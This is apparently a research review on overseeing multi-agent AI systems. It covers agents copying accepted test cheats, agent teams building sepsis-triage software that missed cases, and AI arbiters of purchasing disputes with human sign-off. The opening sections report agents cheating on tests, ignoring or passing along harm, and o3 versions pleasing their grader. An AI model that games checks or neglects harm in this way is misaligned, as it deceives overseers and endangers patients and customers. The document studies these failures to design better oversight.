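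Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the record accepted the cheat. When a teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it. In a separate experiment without labels, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

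The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the new problems, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The habit mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and models differ a great deal. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were also programming problems with a test that no honest solution could pass, which puts unusual pressure on an agent to cheat.

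### Mutual review and a safety lead

Teams of agents can also judge their own work before anyone outside sees it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether this keeps them safe. In one task, agents built software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people:

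(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between lives and money. Each model worked either alone or as a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so capability does not predict the problem well.

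Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Reviews by other programmer agents, dedicated reviewers or the manager did not reliably help, even when the prompt told the reviewers to look for dangers in the system as a whole. A group chat partly closed the gap for some models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, increased the share of sepsis cases caught. The average increase across the five models was 26 percentage points, slightly more than the advantage of working alone, though this worked less well with two of the models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably and increased the share by 32 points.

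The transcripts suggest why review did so little. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and when they noticed harm they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but they explained the news results less well. The experiments used only Claude models. The main sepsis score counts the patients whose sepsis the software caught, so an LLM judge's preferences cannot have produced that result.

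Unlike the reviewers, the safety lead had both a duty and the power to act on it, but that combination was not enough by itself. In another version, Srinivasan and colleagues told all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem, whoever had caused it. That did not close the gap either.

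## What the human studies imply for AI overseers and arbiters of AI

Suppose a hotel and a linen wholesaler each use an AI purchasing agent, software that negotiates and places orders on its own. The hotel's agent orders $600 of towels from the wholesaler's agent "for delivery by Friday". At 8 pm on Friday, a driver leaves the boxes outside the hotel's locked loading dock. The staff find them on Monday morning, after the wedding they were meant for. The wholesaler's agent records a delivery on Friday, while the hotel's agent records one on Monday and asks for a refund. An AI arbiter reads the order, the messages and the truck's location data and drafts a ruling in the wholesaler's favor, which an official at an arbitration service signs.

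The location data can prove where the boxes were at 8 pm, but not whether that met the hotel's order. Firms that trade through agents can expect disputes like this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that they agree in advance on what words such as "delivery" mean and how to settle disputes, because otherwise each firm can insist that its agent acted correctly.

### Proposals for disputes between agents

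Many of the systems that let AI agents trade do not cover disputes. AP2, for example, lets an agent prove that its user authorised a purchase, but *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that AP2 does not define escrow, reimbursement or dispute resolution. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* (2026) counts more than twenty such protocols and says that none of them address what happens when a transaction goes wrong. That page promotes its own protocol, and separate proposals for handling disputes already existed, including the IETF's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), a draft machine-readable procedure. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* warns that without such arrangements, courts will settle these disputes with legal doctrines that were not designed for AI agents.

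A more recent draft by Stone (2026) in *ADRP* is much more detailed. Agents may flag a problem, but only the firms behind them may file a dispute. AI arbitrators decide disputes of up to $1,000 within four hours, and human arbitrators decide larger ones within 24 hours. The hotel would pay $60 to file, which is 10% of the order's value, and would get it back if it won.

In Stone's example, a small business sends an agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland. The business means Portland, Oregon, but doesn't name the state in the order, and the agent books a room in Portland, Maine. The AI panel returns $175 to the business and awards the seller $75. The business also loses half of its $25 filing fee, so it ends up with $162.50 of its $250. Ambiguity like this may be common. Stone cites data from Kleros, an online arbitration system, in which about 40% of cases depended on what the parties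 had agreed rather than on what they had done.

No human would sign a $600 ruling under Stone's proposal. Abba Baba (2026), a company that resolves disputes between agents, argues that a human review of 48 to 72 hours is useless to agents that make decisions in seconds. It used to have five randomly chosen agents vote on each dispute, but stopped because the vote took 48 hours to assemble and gave agents an opportunity to collude. It now uses and sells AI evaluation, so its assessment of the alternatives isn't impartial.

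### Whose acceptance matters

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses an AI system rather than the people its decisions affect. In the towel dispute, the official, the two firms and the public could each judge the ruling differently, and the agents could change their behaviour because of it.

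The hotel bears the loss. If its $600 is in escrow, software can pay the wholesaler as soon as the official signs, so the hotel cannot disobey. Tyler asks whether people obey an authority they think is fair, but that therefore matters less here than whether the hotel appeals, sues or stops using the service.

The instrumental explanation of voice should apply to the firms largely unchanged. The hotel's manager may know that a sign on the dock says deliveries end at 5 pm, which neither agent recorded, and she will want to tell the arbiter. The relational explanation applies less well because a company has no feelings, though the owner of a small hotel might take the ruling personally. A firm with hundreds of disputes a year can also check whether the arbiter is consistent, as Alibaba's warehouse workers could.

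Some of a firm's unhappiness after losing before an AI arbiter will come from the loss itself. In an online experiment with 929 participants, Pfeuffer found that a favourable outcome predicted the perceived fairness and acceptance of an AI system's decisions better than any other factor. To measure algorithm aversion among its customers, a service would need to compare firms that lost before an AI arbiter with firms that lost before a human one.

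Findings about automation bias apply most directly to the official, who does much the same job as the people in those studies. She may also have less time than they did. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), humans cannot approve every action that agents take, so they should make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is. A $600 refund is small and easy to reverse, so on this advice the official might reasonably sign it after a glance, or not see it at all.

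Like most participants in vignette experiments, members of the public judge somebody else's case. They are unlikely to care about one load of towels, but they may care who answers for thousands of such rulings. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 978 people in China read about an AI system that calculates welfare payments, which staff then confirm. Participants thought the arrangement most legitimate when the staff had to answer for mistakes, and least legitimate when the AI system did. The differences were small (*d* was about 0.15 between having the staff answer and having the system's developers answer). By analogy, people would want the official to answer for the towel ruling.

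She can do so only if she had some control over it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed as a condition for autonomous weapons that we should be able to trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. An official who signs a ruling without reading it can influence the ruling but doesn't understand it.

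We can't learn anything about the two agents from findings about dignity and respect, but a ruling can still change what they do. If the wholesaler's agent can read that leaving boxes at a locked dock counts as delivery, it may arrange more deliveries like that, much as Vaid's agents copied cheats that had been accepted. If its developer also uses rulings as a training signal, the agent may learn to please the arbiter rather than the customer, as versions of o3 increasingly did with their grader. Stone wants later arbitrators to look up similar rulings and either cite them or explain why the new case is different. This should make rulings more consistent, but it could also spread an early mistake.

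### Does aversion vanish when no person is on trial?

One could argue that algorithm aversion is irrelevant when an AI system judges another AI system. People object to AI judges because a person deserves a human hearing, and in this case no person is on trial.

The claim about hearings fits poorly with the mediation results from the robot court experiments, which suggest that the objection comes more from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness. A hotel that thinks the arbiter misreads location data has the same complaint whether a person or an agent ordered the towels. Those results have weaknesses, and the desire for a human hearing may be part of the objection, but the argument works only if that desire is the whole objection.

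A ruling on an AI agent affects the people behind it, which the claim that no person is on trial overlooks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that US law does not hold agents responsible for what they do. If the arbiter rules against the hotel's agent, the hotel loses $600, and the employee who set up the agent may have to explain herself. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* therefore recommends establishing who is ultimately behind an agent's action and what authority they gave it.

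The argument is stronger when a developer uses an LLM judge to compare two draft answers from a chatbot, since no customer immediately loses anything if the verdict is wrong. But the developer may use that verdict to help train a chatbot that later refuses someone a refund.

Aversion might still be weaker in the towel dispute, but for a reason unrelated to an AI system being judged. Qin and colleagues' framework predicts appreciation for a question such as when the truck arrived, though less clearly for whether leaving boxes outside a locked dock counts as delivery. The prediction would be the same if two human buyers had arranged the sale.

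An experiment could separate these explanations. Participants would read about the towel dispute with either human buyers or AI agents and either a human or an AI arbiter, while the firms and the $600 stayed the same. If people object to AI judges because a person deserves a human hearing, the fairness gap should be smaller when agents made the deal. If the gap with human buyers and the spread of ratings were the same as in the second robot court study, the experiment would need about 4,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap half as large with agents.

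There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, and there is very little direct evidence on whether people trust AI to supervise AI. All of the possible overseers in Wang's study were human. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) is about how honest people are when a machine or a person checks their claims, so its machines monitor people rather than AI. It notes that research on behaviour under automated monitoring is largely absent.

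In the closest study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers were true. Some checked the answers with a PDF, and others with an explanation written by a language model. Those with the explanation relied more on the answers and had more trust in the AI that produced them, but they trusted the explanation no more than the others trusted the PDF. Similarly, if the arbiter's draft fluently explains why the wholesaler's agent was right, the official may come to trust that agent more without thinking especially highly of the arbiter. But the participants were checking facts, and nobody asked them whether one AI system should have authority over another.

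### Does over-reliance replace aversion?

Conversely, people may come to trust AI arbiters too much, because a human signature reassures them whether or not the signer checked anything. This could happen as people get used to AI, and two meta-analyses found that resistance to it is shrinking. Over-reliance can also begin before aversion fades, since the hotel's owner may resent the machine while the official signs everything it drafts.

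There is good evidence that a human's signature on an AI ruling reassures people even after a brief review, as Chen and colleagues found with hybrid courts. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reviews the wider research and finds strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that doing so reduces the risks.

The effect isn't universal, however. *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) describes two experiments on investment research. In the first, people read the same report with different labels. They found it least credible when the label said that a human had supervised an AI system, but the differences were small and the labels didn't affect how people invested. In the second, credibility depended mostly on whether people inferred that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it". A signature may therefore reassure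 the hotel manager only if she thinks the official understands deliveries and had time to look. It would be healthy for her trust to depend on those things if she could check them, but she sees only the signature.

The worry that the official won't really check the AI's ruling looks more justified. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. A good reviewer would show a much larger difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who rated the accuracy of AI-generated text also tended to rely too much on an AI assistant when they saw its overall verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence.

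Paoli (2026), in *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, reports a more encouraging result from a paid experiment. Reviewers overruled decisions about how to divide money between workers no more often when an AI system made them than when a human did. They intervened in about a third of cases, so they did not simply approve everything. But they were mostly applying their own idea of a fair division, which takes little effort, whereas the official has to notice that the arbiter overlooked a sign on a dock. The study also doesn't show that people reviewed either the AI's or the human's decisions well.

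Overruling the arbiter more often wouldn't necessarily help. If the arbiter is right 90% of the time and the official is right 80% of the time, and she replaces its answer with hers whenever they disagree, the service will be right 80% of the time. She is useful only if she can tell which drafts are likely to be wrong. If her signature makes firms more confident in a system she cannot correct, they may trust it with larger orders. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that AI systems that monitor other agents have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch, and that the trust they create could make a failure spread further.

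### What an arbitration service could do

The service could respond to these findings in several ways, each with a drawback. The suggestions below are inferences from research on people or on LLM judges, since nobody seems to have tested any of them in disputes between agents.

If people's doubts are mainly about accuracy, the service should publish how often its arbiter is wrong, with separate figures for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting, since the two rates can differ widely. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI overseers checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations were correct, and others broke one of the user's requirements, such as a low price. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, but the worst of them also rejected 58% of the correct ones, even when it saw no explanation of how the recommendation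 was made.

Suppose an arbiter with that record hears 100 complaints about deliveries, of which 10 are justified. It upholds all 10, but also about 52 of the other 90, so roughly five out of six of its rulings against sellers are wrong. A service that advertised only its success at detecting bad deliveries would be hiding this, so it should publish the rate for each kind of mistake.

Measuring these rates requires closed cases whose answers experts know, and the service would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the model. Customers may also make poor use of the figures. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved reasoning and estimation problems with AI advice. Disclaimers and marks on uncertain words made people rely less on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but generally did not help them tell when to rely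 on the advice.

A hearing for the affected firm also seems worthwhile, because hearings raised the perceived fairness of algorithms in the robot court experiments and the manager may know something the agents missed. The hearing must be able to change the ruling, since otherwise it would only make the hotel feel better. It also takes up the manager's time and delays a process that firms chose for its speed. Under Stone's proposal, the hotel would have 72 hours to file a dispute. If that period began when the wholesaler's agent recorded the delivery at 8 pm on Friday, staff who found the boxes at 9 am on Monday would have only 11 hours left to act.

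The service should give reasons that the hotel and the official can check. For example, it should cite the exact message about Friday instead of just saying "I verified the delivery terms." The experiment on restaurant recommendations supports this. The models saw either no account of how the recommendation was made or one of three increasingly detailed accounts. Each step up in detail raised their odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about 44%, so the fullest account roughly tripled those odds (1.44³ ≈ 3). Labelling each review with the restaurant it described greatly reduced these mistakes.

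Two Anthropic models in the experiment were hardly affected by the length of the account, so the problem may not arise with every arbiter. The evidence of each error was also always visible, but in real disputes it often isn't. Still, long reasons take time to read, even if they are honest. It seems sensible for the official to see the order, the messages and the location data before the arbiter's verdict. This would make every review slower, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that effective oversight can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using autonomous agents.

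Appeals should go to a different decider, because copies of one model may repeat the same mistake. Stone proposes a panel of five for appeals, drawn from a different part of the pool of arbitrators. That helps only if the new panel runs on different models, and Stone accordingly suggests choosing arbitrators from several model providers and checking whether their rulings are correlated. The hotel would pay 15% of the order's value, or $90, to appeal. If it loses this fee when it fails and gets it back when it wins, the appeal breaks even when

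*p* × $600 = (1 − *p*) × $90

where *p* is the chance of winning, which gives about 13%. If the manager also spends two hours on the appeal and her time is worth $50 an hour, the hotel needs a chance of about 28%. Many wrong rulings on small orders would therefore stand. The hotel would also have just 12 hours to appeal, so a ruling issued at 8 pm could become final before the manager arrived at work.

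The service should also use an arbiter built independently of both purchasing agents, since some LLM judges favour their own answers or those of related models. It would have to know which models the firms use, which they may want to keep secret, and it might have to give up the most accurate arbiter because one firm uses the same model. Even an independent arbiter may favour model-written text, as many models seem to. This bias matters little while both agents write the submissions. But if the hotel's manager writes her own account and the wholesaler's agent writes the other, the arbiter may favour the wholesaler's for its style. A hearing could then put the hotel at a disadvantage unless the service rewrote both accounts in the same style, which might lose a detail.

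Finally, the service could plant errors in the drafts to test whether the official checks them. Asking her how well she checks would not be reliable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw AI coding agents were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Records of how long the official spends on a file would therefore be misleading too, since she could spend that time on checks that cannot reveal the error. The planted errors should include some that she can find only by opening the right document, such as a wrong delivery time in a ruling.

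If she reviews 40 drafts a day and the service adds one with a planted error, her workload rises by 2.5%. After 100 working days, or about five months, she will have seen 100 planted errors. If she caught 60 of them, her true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to show that her approval is less reliable than the hotel assumes. The service would have to make sure that no planted ruling took effect, and change the errors often enough that she could not learn to recognise them. If it found that she missed most of them, it would have to give her fewer drafts or stop telling customers that a human reviews every ruling.
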